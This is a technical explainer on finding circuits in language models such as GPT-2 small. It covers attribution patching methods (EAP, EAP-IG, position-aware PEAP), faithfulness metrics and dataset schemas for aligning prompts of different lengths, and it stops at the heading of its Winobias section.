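# Finding circuits in language models when prompts vary in length and follow no template

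## Circuits, token positions and why templates are used

A circuit is a small part of a language model's computation that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers look for circuits as part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts people can understand. They usually use a template, a fixed sentence frame with slots for different names, nouns or numbers, to make hundreds of prompts with the same structure. The third word, for example, has the same role in every prompt from a single template, but its role varies in ordinary text, and this causes problems for the standard methods at two separate points.

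### Inside the model

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token's position is its place in the input, counted from the start. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, for each token position. In each layer, attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) read the stream and add their outputs to it. A head at one position gives each earlier position a weight and copies information from those with the most weight, while an MLP reads only the vector at its own position. Only attention heads can therefore move information from one word to another, so a circuit for a behaviour that involves several words has to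 include heads that read at one position and write at another. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model that researchers have used for much of their work on circuits, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP.

### Two standard tasks

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI), the task most often reused in later work. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. The metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The prompts came from 15 templates, filled with names, places and objects of exactly one token each.

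In the IOI circuit, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Researchers still pick the task for its convenience. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because, among other reasons, the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and the template varies along controlled dimensions.

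The other standard task is Greater-Than. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) used a single template for it. One prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and a valid continuation is any two-digit ending above 41. The metric is the probability the model gives to valid endings minus the probability it gives to invalid ones. GPT-2 small scored 81.7% over 10,000 prompts. In the circuit, attention heads carry the start year from its position to the end of the prompt, where the last few MLPs raise the probability of later years.

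The noun in the Greater-Than template comes from a pool of 120 things that can last, such as wars, dynasties and pilgrimages. GPT-2's tokenizer splits the year 1741 into "17" and "41" but keeps 1700 whole, so the researchers excluded every year that forms a single token.

### Graphs, ablation and faithfulness

To search for circuits automatically, researchers treat the model as a computation graph. Its nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the logits. An edge connects two nodes when the output of the first feeds the input of the second. Every component adds its output to the residual stream and so affects everything downstream, which creates many edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the logits.

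That count includes each component once. A finer graph has a separate copy of each component at every position, so it represents what a head does at "John" separately from what it does at "store". It is also far bigger. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 small on one set of IOI prompts.

To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it by replacing its activation (the vector it outputs) and see how the prediction changes. The simplest replacement is zero, but later components may rely on the average value of what they receive, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They instead used the component's mean activation over a reference set of prompts. Averaging removes whatever varies across the reference set and keeps whatever is constant, so they built the set from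 sentences with the same grammar as IOI prompts but with three unrelated names and no repeated name.

The replacement can also come from a counterfactual prompt, a minimally changed version of the original. For Greater-Than, the counterfactual prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". A component that normally favours endings above 41 will favour endings above 01 with this input, and the model's answers get worse. For IOI, one can change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Overwriting an activation with its value on another prompt is called activation patching.

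A good circuit should reproduce the behaviour without help from the rest of the model. The test is to ablate every edge outside the circuit C and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Write m for the metric, M for the full model and "empty" for the model with every edge ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, then define faithfulness as

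faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(M) − m(empty))

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the circuit 2.9. The faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the logit difference that ablation removes. Without the subtraction, the circuit would score 2.9/3.5, or 83%, and an empty circuit would score 14% instead of 0. Wang and colleagues compared the circuit's logit difference directly with the full model's, and on that measure their 26-head circuit reaches 87% of the full model's performance.

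Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components work against the right answer, so a circuit that omits them can score higher than the full model. The IOI circuit has two strong heads of this kind. The choice of ablation also changes the score. Citing earlier work by Miller and colleagues, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that this choice can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

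### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a new run of the model for every edge, which even in GPT-2 small means tens of thousands of runs. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate. Treat the metric m as a function of the activation on one edge, with everything else about the prompt fixed. Let e be that activation on the original prompt and e* its value on the counterfactual. A first-order Taylor expansion around e gives

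m(e*) ≈ m(e) + (e* − e) · ∂m/∂e

Moving m(e) to the left-hand side leaves the estimated effect of the patch:

m(e*) − m(e) ≈ (e* − e) · ∂m/∂e

The right-hand side is the attribution score. The dot is a dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. One run on each prompt gives the activations of every edge, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so the number of passes no longer depends on how many edges are scored.

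Suppose an edge carries two numbers, which are (2.0, −1.0) on the original prompt and (0.5, 0.0) on the counterfactual, and the gradient of the logit difference is (0.8, 0.3). The activation changes by (−1.5, 1.0), so the score is −1.5 × 0.8 + 1.0 × 0.3 = −0.9. Patching this edge should lower the logit difference by 0.9, say from 3.0 to 2.1, so the edge supports the right answer. This estimate assumes that the logit difference changes linearly between the two activations. If it doesn't, the actual patch might lower the logit difference only to 2.5.

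Errors of that size do occur. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the estimate to build a search method called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP scores every edge, averages the scores over many pairs of prompts, and keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. In a small model that completes Python docstrings, they compared the scores with the effects of real patches. The scores fit the true effects poorly (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. EAP still recovered hand-found circuits better overall than ACDC, an earlier method that prunes edges by actually patching them. Rough scores may be enough because a circuit's important edges only need to rank near the top. The hand-found circuits may also be a poor standard for comparison, and Syed and colleagues call them imperfect.

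A gradient at a single point can miss an effect entirely. Suppose the metric is m = min(e, 1), which rises with the activation e until e reaches 1 and then stays flat. The activation is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching in the counterfactual activation would lower the metric by 1, but the gradient at e = 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues designed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) for this problem. It averages the gradient over several inputs that blend the counterfactual into the original. With five blends, the activation in the toy case takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at the first two values and 0 at the other three, so its average is 0.4. Multiplying this by the change of −2 gives −0.8, close to the true value of −1.

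In their tests on six tasks with GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP. The gap was widest on tasks such as subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits stayed completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. On IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patches quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG had the best average in the wider comparison by Mueller and colleagues, and later studies have adopted it as a standard tool. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), for example, uses it to find all its circuits.

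### Where positions have to match

The attribution score includes the difference e* − e between two activations at the same token position. For example, EAP subtracts the vector at position 8 of the original prompt from the vector at position 8 of the counterfactual. In the Greater-Than prompt about the war, position 8 holds "41" in the original and "01" in the counterfactual, so the difference isolates the change of year. EAP-IG also requires matching positions because it blends the two inputs token by token before computing any gradient.

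The other need arises when scores are averaged over examples. A method that keeps positions apart adds an edge's score at position 8 in one prompt to the same edge's score at position 8 in the next. The sum is meaningful only if position 8 plays the same role in both prompts. Any such method therefore needs an alignment, a rule for matching positions across inputs. If all prompts share one template and the slot-fillers have fixed length, the rule is trivial because each position plays the same role in every prompt.

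Haklay and colleagues show that changing a single noun, from "war" to "Black Plague", can misalign token positions between prompts. If "Black" and "Plague" are one token each, every later token moves one position to the right.

| Position | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with "war" | war | lasted | 41 | to | the | 17 | none |
| Prompt with "Black Plague" | Black | Plague | 17 | 41 | to | year | 17 |

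If someone tests what the noun contributes by using the "Black Plague" sentence as the counterfactual for the "war" sentence, the subtraction compares "17" with "41" at position 8 and "41" with "to" at position 9. The scores will be large, but they reflect the shift in position rather than the change of noun. Position 13, where the longer prompt makes its prediction, has no counterpart in the shorter prompt. An experimenter who only wants to vary the year can avoid the shift by keeping "Black Plague" in both prompts and changing 1741 to 1701. The new year must still split into the same number of tokens as the old one. Using 1700 would make the counterfactual one token too short.

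The repair does not fix the problem with averaging scores across prompts. An edge might matter only at the last two digits of the start year, scoring −0.6 there and 0 everywhere else. Those digits are at position 8 in the "war" prompt and position 9 in the "Black Plague" prompt. Averaged over the two prompts, the edge scores −0.3 at each position, because it matters at each one in only half of the data. A cut-off at an absolute score of 0.4 would discard the edge at both positions.

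Mean ablation has the same weakness because it also averages over prompts. A given position plays different roles in different IOI templates, so Wang and colleagues computed each mean only over sentences from the same template.

Most automatic methods avoid the trouble with averages by pooling an edge's scores, adding them up over all positions to give each edge a single number. Prompts of any length can then contribute to one average. However, pooling loses the information about where in the sentence the edge mattered, and positive and negative scores at different positions can cancel. Matched pairs are also still needed, because pooling comes after the subtraction.

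### Five hand-picked roles

In their work on IOI, Wang and colleagues distinguished token positions without relying on a single template. Across their 15 templates, they identified five roles, each filled by one token, and described the circuit in terms of these roles instead of position numbers.

| Role | Token in the example prompt | What attention heads do there |
|---|---|---|
| IO | Mary | The final heads read the answer from here |
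| S1 | first "John" | Heads at S2 look back to it and detect the repetition |
| S1+1 | went | Heads store here the information that "John" came just before |
| S2 | second "John" | Heads record that the name is a repeat |
| End | to | Heads suppress "John" and copy "Mary" to the output |

The roles stay the same when their positions in the sentence change. If the prompt begins "When John and Mary went", then S1 is the second token instead of the fourth and S1+1 is "and", but the description of the circuit still applies. Haklay and colleagues call this partial alignment. A dataset like Greater-Than has full alignment, because every position matches across all prompts.

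Partial alignment was enough to build a faithful circuit for IOI. But it required a good deal of manual work by people who had studied where the heads attend, and it is hard to see how anyone could choose the five roles for a behaviour whose mechanism is still unknown. Each role has to be a single token, which rules out "Black Plague" and most surnames. The words between the roles, such as "to the store", have no label, so the description cannot include a component that acts at those positions. Dataset schemas, which divide the whole prompt into labelled spans of any length, developed from this compromise.

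The roles also cover only what the templates contain. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence, "Mary had a good day", between the two clauses of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI prompts. An extra sentence about John had no comparable effect. In the altered prompts, the heads that normally attend to the second "John" also attended to the second "Mary". The original templates never produce this pattern, and the circuit's description does not cover it.

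Other circuits carry over to new sentence frames. Hanna and colleagues ran Greater-Than circuits on prompts about price ranges and on bare sequences of numbers, and faithfulness stayed high. A circuit found with one template may therefore be general or narrow, and testing it on more prompts from that template cannot show which it is.

### Equal length in current software

Researchers who want to move beyond templates still face tools that require paired prompts. CircuitKIT, a Python library that Seth and colleagues released in July 2026, offers thirteen discovery algorithms and turns a user's table of questions and answers into pairs of prompts. It keeps one score per component, so different examples need not line up with each other. But the library requires the two prompts in a pair to have the same number of tokens and the same target position, because EAP and EAP-IG subtract activations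 at each position.

CircuitKIT has three settings for pairs that fail. "Filter", the default whenever a tokenizer is available, discards them. "Pad_question" inserts neutral tokens into the question part of the counterfactual, and "none" skips the step. Seth and colleagues defend filtering because a misaligned pair would put spurious signal into the scores, and the shifted "Black Plague" subtraction supports this. But filtering also determines which data the circuit describes. A user whose counterfactuals swap "war" for "Black Plague" loses those pairs, and the remaining data resemble a template more closely than the original table did. An equal token count also doesn't guarantee that matching positions hold matching words. Users without counterfactuals can use two of the library's algorithms, IBCircuit and CD-T, which work from the original prompts alone and so involve no subtraction between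 prompts.

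## Scoring each token position separately

When a method pools an edge's scores over all token positions, the resulting circuit contains that edge either at every position or at none. Haklay and colleagues identified two ways pooling can misrank edges. They developed position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), which scores each edge at each position, along with the connections from one position to another.

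### Two faults of pooled scores

If an edge scores +100 at one position and −95 at another, its pooled score is 5, so it ranks below an edge that scores 6 at a single position and 0 everywhere else. This cancellation lowers recall, the share of important edges that end up in the circuit.

The other fault of pooling is that it overestimates edges with small effects at many positions. An edge that scores 5 at each of ten positions has a pooled score of 50 and outranks an edge that scores 40 at one position. If the circuit has room for only one of them, the search drops the second edge, despite its large effect at one position. Overestimation lowers precision, the share of the circuit's edges that are important.

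Adding up absolute scores would prevent the cancellation, because +100 and −95 would count as 195. It would not help with the overestimation, since all the scores in that example are already positive. Ranking edges by their largest absolute score at any position would avoid both errors in these examples, but the circuit would still include each selected edge at every position, even where the edge does nothing.

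A pooled score estimates the effect of patching the edge at all positions at once, where effects of +100 and −95 would leave the metric almost unchanged. It is a misleading measure of the edge's importance to the computation, because two large, opposite effects probably belong in any explanation of the behaviour, even if they offset each other.

### How much the rankings change

Haklay and colleagues measured both faults on IOI in GPT-2 small, using scores from plain EAP. To measure cancellation, they ranked the edges in two ways. In the first, they took the absolute value of every score before adding, so nothing could cancel. In the second, they added an edge's scores over the positions in each prompt, took the absolute value of that sum, and then added these values over prompts. To measure overestimation, they compared the sum of absolute scores over positions with the largest absolute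 score at any one position.

In each case they took the top edges from both rankings and calculated the share that appeared in one list but not the other. Scores depend on which prompts are in the sample, so two lists could differ a little even without either fault. As a control, they applied a single ranking method to three subsets of the data and averaged the pairwise differences between the resulting lists.

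| Edges compared | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so the top 1% contains about 325. Allowing scores to cancel replaces about 56 of these, whereas the control, a different sample of prompts, replaces about 13. Cancellation also changes the order within the top 1% more, with a rank correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.985 for the control (1 would mean an identical order).

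The rankings differ most at the top, which matters most for small circuits. But the comparison does not show which ranking is better. Real patches of the disputed edges could show this, but the comparison does not include them. The evidence on overestimation is especially hard to interpret, because an edge with a small effect at ten positions may well belong in the circuit.

### Why plain EAP stays within one position

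An EAP score multiplies the change in one component's output by the gradient of the metric at the input of a later component. Both are taken at the same token position, because the later component reads from the residual stream at the position where the earlier one writes to it. To get a separate score for each position, one can just leave out the sum over positions.

Even then, the EAP graph would have no edge for information that moves between positions. In the IOI prompt about Mary and John, the name "Mary" is at position 2 and the model makes its prediction at position 14. Attention heads carry information about the name from position 2 to position 14.

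Researchers who found circuits by hand connected two positions if a head at one attended strongly to the other. Haklay and colleagues object that this method does not scale, that it leaves room for human bias, and that strong attention may not mean a causal effect on the output. In the published version of their paper, they acknowledge that some earlier automatic methods could in principle treat positions separately, but researchers had tried them only in narrow or highly templated settings.

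### How PEAP scores a connection between positions

PEAP adds crossing edges, which connect copies of the same attention head at different positions. To see what these edges carry, consider how a head computes its output. At each position it derives three vectors from the residual stream, a query, a key and a value. The head at position t compares its query q_t with the key at every position up to t, and the better the match, the more of that position's value it takes. In symbols,

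z_t = W_O · [v_1, …, v_t] · softmax([q_t·k_1, …, q_t·k_t] / √d)

Dividing by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key vector, keeps the match scores in a moderate range. The softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The attention head multiplies the values by these weights and adds the results, and the matrix W_O converts the sum into a vector for the residual stream.

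An earlier position s can affect z_t through its value, its key, or the match between its key and the query at t. PEAP has a separate edge for each. To score an edge, it replaces the relevant vector with its counterfactual version, marked with an asterisk, and recomputes the head's output.

Patching the value at s:

z_t* = W_O · [v_1, …, v_s*, …, v_t] · softmax([q_t·k_1, …, q_t·k_t] / √d)

Patching the key at s:

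z_t* = W_O · [v_1, …, v_t] · softmax([q_t·k_1, …, q_t·k_s*, …, q_t·k_t] / √d)

Patching the query at t, but only where it meets the key at s:

z_t* = W_O · [v_1, …, v_t] · softmax([q_t·k_1, …, q_t*·k_s, …, q_t·k_t] / √d)

The score is then the change in the head's output times the gradient of the metric with respect to that output:

score = (z_t* − z_t) · ∂m/∂z_t

Suppose a head at position 3 gives weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to positions 1, 2 and 3. Each value is a single number, 4 at position 1 and 0 at the other two, and W_O is 1, so the output is 0.5 × 4 = 2. On the counterfactual prompt, the value at position 1 is 0. Patching in that value changes the output from 2 to 0, a difference of −2. If the gradient is 0.5, the value edge scores −2 × 0.5 = −1.

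Patching the key at position 1 leaves the value at 4 but changes the weights. If the weight on position 1 falls to 0.2, the softmax raises the other two to 0.4 each. The output is now 0.8, and the key edge's score is −1.2 × 0.5 = −0.6. So in IOI, a value edge from "Mary" to the end of the prompt can represent what a head copies, while key and query edges represent its attention to "Mary" rather than "John".

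The calculation needs no further runs of the model, because EAP's two forward passes and one backward pass already supply every vector in the formulas. It computes the softmax exactly and uses a linear estimate only for the step from the head's output to the metric. For that step, PEAP uses the gradient at a single point rather than the integrated gradients of EAP-IG, so it shares EAP's weakness where the metric is locally flat.

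PEAP scores query edges by changing the query's match with one key at a time, whereas substituting a counterfactual query would normally change the match with every key at once. Because the softmax makes the attention weights depend on each other, the separate scores may not add up to the effect of replacing the whole query.

### The size of the graph

The position-aware graph for IOI has about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. Both figures are averages over prompts that name the indirect object first.

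Most of the edges in GPT-2 small are copies of edges that EAP already has. A 16-token prompt has 16 copies of each of EAP's 32,491 edges, or about 520,000 in total. It also has about 52,000 edges that cross between positions, three per head for each of the 120 pairs of different positions, across 144 heads. Doubling the prompt's length roughly doubles the number of copies and quadruples the number of crossing edges, so crossing edges make up a larger share of the graph in long prompts.

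### From scores to a connected circuit

Taking the highest-scoring edges from such a graph often leaves fragments that have no path from the input to the prediction. Haklay and colleagues therefore adapted a greedy algorithm from Hanna and colleagues that builds the circuit backwards, starting from the logits at the final position. Each step considers the edges that lead into nodes already in the circuit and adds the one with the largest absolute score, together with the node at its other end. With crossing edges, that node can be at an earlier position.

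After a chosen number of steps, every node in the circuit has a path to the logits. Some may have no path from the input, so the algorithm then removes any node that does not connect to a token embedding, the vector that represents a token before the first layer.

The order of the steps can exclude a strong edge. Suppose a small graph has two routes from an embedding to the logits, one through component A and one through component B.

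| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| A to logits | 3 |
| Embedding to A | 2 |
| B to logits | 1 |
| Embedding to B | 50 |

With a budget of three edges, the algorithm adds the edges scoring 3, 2 and 1 in that order. It cannot add the edge scoring 50 until B is in the circuit, and by then the budget has run out. The final clean-up removes B because nothing connects it to the embedding, leaving only two edges in the circuit. With a budget of four, the circuit would have included both routes.

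### The Greater-Than comparison

Haklay and colleagues first compared PEAP with pooled EAP on Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. They used 500 prompts to find circuits and another 500 to evaluate them, keeping only prompts that the model completes correctly. The prompts all line up, so they could average scores at each position. They could not repeat the comparison on Llama-3-8B because its accuracy on the task is 0%. Its tokenizer splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so a prompt ending in two digits is unfamiliar to the model.

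They measured each circuit's soft and hard faithfulness. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's metric divided by the full model's, m(C)/m(M), without subtracting the score of an empty circuit. Hard faithfulness is the fraction of prompts on which the circuit and the full model have the same most likely next token.

Hard and soft faithfulness can give different results. If the start year is 1741, the full model might rank "48" first while the circuit ranks "52" first. Hard faithfulness would then be 0, but soft faithfulness could be close to 1 because both years are valid. On IOI, a circuit might reduce the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.5 and still rank "Mary" first, giving a hard faithfulness of 1 but a soft faithfulness of only 0.14. Haklay and colleagues prefer the hard measure because it follows what the model outputs. For Greater-Than, however, it is stricter than the task, which accepts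 any later year.

The PEAP circuits were about as faithful as the pooled ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of this reduction presumably comes from how the comparison counts edges. Every Greater-Than prompt has 12 tokens, so one pooled edge counts as 12 edges in the larger graph, which could account for roughly one order of magnitude. This reduction is useful to anyone who wants to know at which positions a component acts, but it doesn't mean that the circuit involves fewer heads or MLPs.

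The baseline was also plain EAP. A comparison with EAP-IG would show how much of the advantage remains once the pooled method uses better gradients.

### Pooled methods since PEAP

Researchers have continued to work on methods that do not score positions separately. In November 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop published the results of a shared task on finding circuits, based on the MIB benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. Three teams submitted eight methods (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The four tasks were IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school-level science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC).

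For each model and task, teams uploaded a list of nodes and edges, each with a score or a yes-or-no value. The nodes are whole heads and MLPs, and the instructions don't mention token positions, so the submissions presumably gave each edge one value for the entire prompt. In the event's second track, on locating variables such as the carried digit in an addition, participants could upload a script that chose token positions separately for each example.

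The benchmark tests circuits of many sizes and plots faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. If faithfulness were 2 at every size, CPR would be 2 and CMD would be 1. A higher CPR is better, but the best CMD is 0, which means a perfect match, so a circuit that outperforms the full model gets a better CPR and a worse CMD than one that matches it.

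One team averaged the scores of several methods, including EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which edges to remove. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for standard EAP-IG. Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the metric.

Bootstrapped edge selection, from Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, deals with scores that change sign between samples. Over ten samples of IOI prompts, 9.1% of GPT-2 small's edges had both positive and negative EAP-IG scores. To filter such edges out, the team drew ten new datasets from the training data with replacement, scored every edge on each, and computed the interval

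mean ± 1.96 × (standard deviation / √10)

They kept an edge only if the whole interval was on one side of a threshold. With a threshold of zero and a standard deviation of 0.4, an edge with a mean score of 0.3 has an interval from about 0.05 to 0.55 and is kept, while an edge with a mean of 0.1 has an interval from about −0.15 to 0.35 and is dropped. This test is more lenient than one using an ordinary 95% interval, because the standard deviation across resampled datasets already measures the uncertainty of the score, and dividing it by √10 narrows the interval without any new data.

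On the validation data, Nikankin and colleagues compared bootstrapping with the usual greedy selection.

| Model and task | CPR, greedy | CPR, bootstrapped | CMD, greedy | CMD, bootstrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2 2B, IOI | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
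| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2 2B, ARC (easy) | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

CPR rises in all six cases, but CMD improves in only two. So the filter is good at finding edges that help the model answer correctly, but less reliable for building a circuit that behaves like the full model.

The stability filter also does not correct for cancellation within a prompt. If an edge scores +100 at one token position and −95 at another in every prompt, its pooled score is 5 in every resampled dataset. The edge passes the filter as perfectly stable, but the search can still discard it because its score is low.

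Nikankin and colleagues also replaced greedy selection with an integer linear program, which looks for the connected set of edges with the highest total score. In the small graph above, it would find the route through B if limited to two edges. In real models, the program found circuits with clearly higher total scores, but they were hardly more faithful. They concluded that attribution scores still differ from the edges' true importance, which suggests that better scores would help more than a better search.

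Another entry, *IPE* by Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), scores entire paths from the input to the logits by removing one path's contribution at a time and leaving the rest of the model's computation unchanged. Because the benchmark accepts only scores for nodes and edges, the team gave each edge the sum of the scores of all paths that use it. This causes another form of overestimation, since an edge on ten weak paths can outrank an edge on one strong path. The method did well on IOI in GPT-2 small, with a CPR of 2.24, but reached only 0.35 in Qwen-2.5. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search covered too few paths in the larger model.

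The published results include no position-aware method, so they cannot show whether PEAP would beat these improved pooled methods. Running PEAP on all of the benchmark's tasks would require a way to line up positions across prompts before averaging, because ARC questions differ in length and wording.

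## Dataset schemas: matching spans of different length

Averaging PEAP's token-level scores over prompts of different lengths requires a rule for which positions correspond. Haklay and colleagues divide every prompt into the same ordered list of labelled spans, which they call a dataset schema. A span is a run of consecutive tokens with a common role, so "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both fill a span called "noun". Each span then counts as a single position in the circuit search, however many tokens it contains.

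### From tokens to spans

A schema has to meet two conditions. Its spans must come in the same order in every prompt, and every token must belong to exactly one of them. Within these limits, whoever writes the schema can divide the prompts by grammar, by meaning or by what they know about the model. (*CircuitKIT* uses the word differently, for the arrangement of columns in a user's table of data.)

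A schema with k spans defines an abstract computation graph with the same structure as the model's graph for an input of k tokens. Each component has one copy per span instead of one per token. For the 14-token IOI prompt about Mary and John, a schema with nine spans reduces GPT-2 small's graph from about 500,000 edges to about 310,000.

Every abstract edge stands for a set of edges in the real graph of a prompt x. If the abstract edge e runs from component u in span s₁ to component v in span s₂, the set is

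f_x(e) = {edges from u at position i to v at position j, with i in s₁ and j in s₂}

Most edges connect two components at the same position, so both ends lie in one span and the edge stands for one token-level edge per token in that span. Crossing edges, which represent attention between positions, stand for more. For example, a value edge from a four-token span to a later three-token span stands for 4 × 3 = 12 token-level edges. Attention from "Plague" back to "Black" stays inside the noun span, so the abstract circuit cannot show which of the two words the information came from.

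The score of an abstract edge is the sum of the scores in its set, averaged over the prompts in the dataset D:

g_S(e) = (1/|D|) · Σ_x Σ_{e′ in f_x(e)} g_x(e′)

Here g_x(e′) is the PEAP score of one token-level edge in prompt x. Suppose an edge scores 0.3 at "Black" and 0.5 at "Plague", so its score for that prompt's noun span is 0.8. In a second prompt, the same edge scores 0.6 at "war". Its average over the two prompts is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7.

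Averaging by position number would have split this effect, giving 0.45 at position 2 and 0.25 at position 3 (if the edge scores 0 at "lasted").

The schema aligns prompts only to compute this average. A prompt and its counterfactual must still have the same number of tokens, so replacing "Black Plague" with "war" still fails.

### From the abstract circuit back to a prompt

The greedy search from the previous experiments builds a circuit from abstract edges. To test that circuit on a prompt, Haklay and colleagues replace each abstract edge with its token-level edges, ablate all other token-level edges, and run the model on the prompt.

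Suppose an abstract circuit has three edges. One connects an MLP to a later head within the noun span, one carries a value from the noun to the final token, and one connects a head at the final token to the logits. This circuit has three token-level edges in the "war" prompt. In the "Black Plague" prompt, the first two edges each become two, so the circuit has five. The circuit's size therefore depends on the prompt, and Haklay and colleagues report the average over all prompts, which is 4 here.

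This way of counting makes the comparison with other methods fair. A schema with a few very long spans would produce circuits with few abstract edges, but each abstract edge would count as many edges in the reported size.

### Schemas written by hand

For IOI, Haklay and colleagues started from the five roles that Wang and colleagues had picked and added spans for the words in between, making nine spans in total. The table shows these spans in two prompts that both name the indirect object first.

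| Span | 14-token prompt | 15-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | When | Then, |
| IO | Mary | Matthew |
| and | and | and |
| S1 | John | Michael |
| S1+1 | went | had |
| action1 | to the store, | a long argument, and afterwards |
| S2 | John | Michael |
| action2 | gave a drink | said |
| to | to | to |

The second "John" is at position 10 and the second "Michael" at position 13, but both are labeled S2. Most of the variation between templates falls within the two "action" spans. These spans also cover words such as "store", which the five roles left unlabeled, so components that act on those words can be assigned to a span.

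The schema for Greater-Than has twelve spans, one for each token in the prompt. The dataset uses only single-token nouns, which excludes "Black Plague", so the schema makes no difference to the average. Only the other two tasks test whether schemas can handle prompts of varying length.

The last task comes from Winobias, a benchmark for gender bias that Zhao and colleagues published in 2018. Each prompt has two professions and a pronoun, and the model has to work out which profession the pronoun refers to. In one example, "The doctor offered apples to the nurse" because "she had too many of them". The model then has to complete a second sentence, "The pronoun she refers to the". The person with too many apples is the one giving them away, so the answer is "doctor".

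| Words in the example | Span |
|---|---|
| The doctor | correct answer |
| offered apples to | interacts with |
| the nurse | wrong answer |
| because | conjunction |
| she | pronoun1 |
| had too many of them | circumstances |
| . | dot |

Each of the six words in the second sentence, "The pronoun she refers to the", has its own span, which brings the total to 13. Haklay and colleagues took this division from the annotations by Zhao and colleagues, with small changes.

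In all three schemas, the final token, where the model makes its prediction, has its own span. Later evidence supports keeping it separate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) is mostly about pooled circuits but includes a check with one EAP-IG score per edge and token. Across five models, the prediction position held 64–74% of the total attribution. The prompts contained a repeated prefix, so the figure may differ for IOI or Winobias.

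### Results on indirect object identification

Haklay and colleagues ran the IOI experiments on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, with 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. They kept only prompts that the model completes correctly. For prompts with the indirect object first, GPT-2 small gets 92.5% right and Llama-3-8B only 71.7%. The counterfactuals have the same structure but three unrelated names, as in "When Dan and David went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to".

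In both models, circuits found with the human-written schema reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits from pooled EAP. Results were similar on prompts with the subject first.

The human-written schema carried over less well to Llama-3-8B. Its roles come from work on GPT-2 small, and schemas written by a language model did slightly better in the larger model. Haklay and colleagues suggest that the human schema may miss details of how Llama-3-8B does the task, and they recommend a separate schema for each pair of task and model.

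These comparisons show that using spans is better than ignoring position, but they don't show how much grouping tokens into spans worsens the circuits. One could measure this by running PEAP separately on each IOI template, where every token lines up, and comparing those circuits with the schema's. If the schema's circuits needed many more edges to be equally faithful, the long "action" spans would be the likely cause.

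### The Winobias experiment

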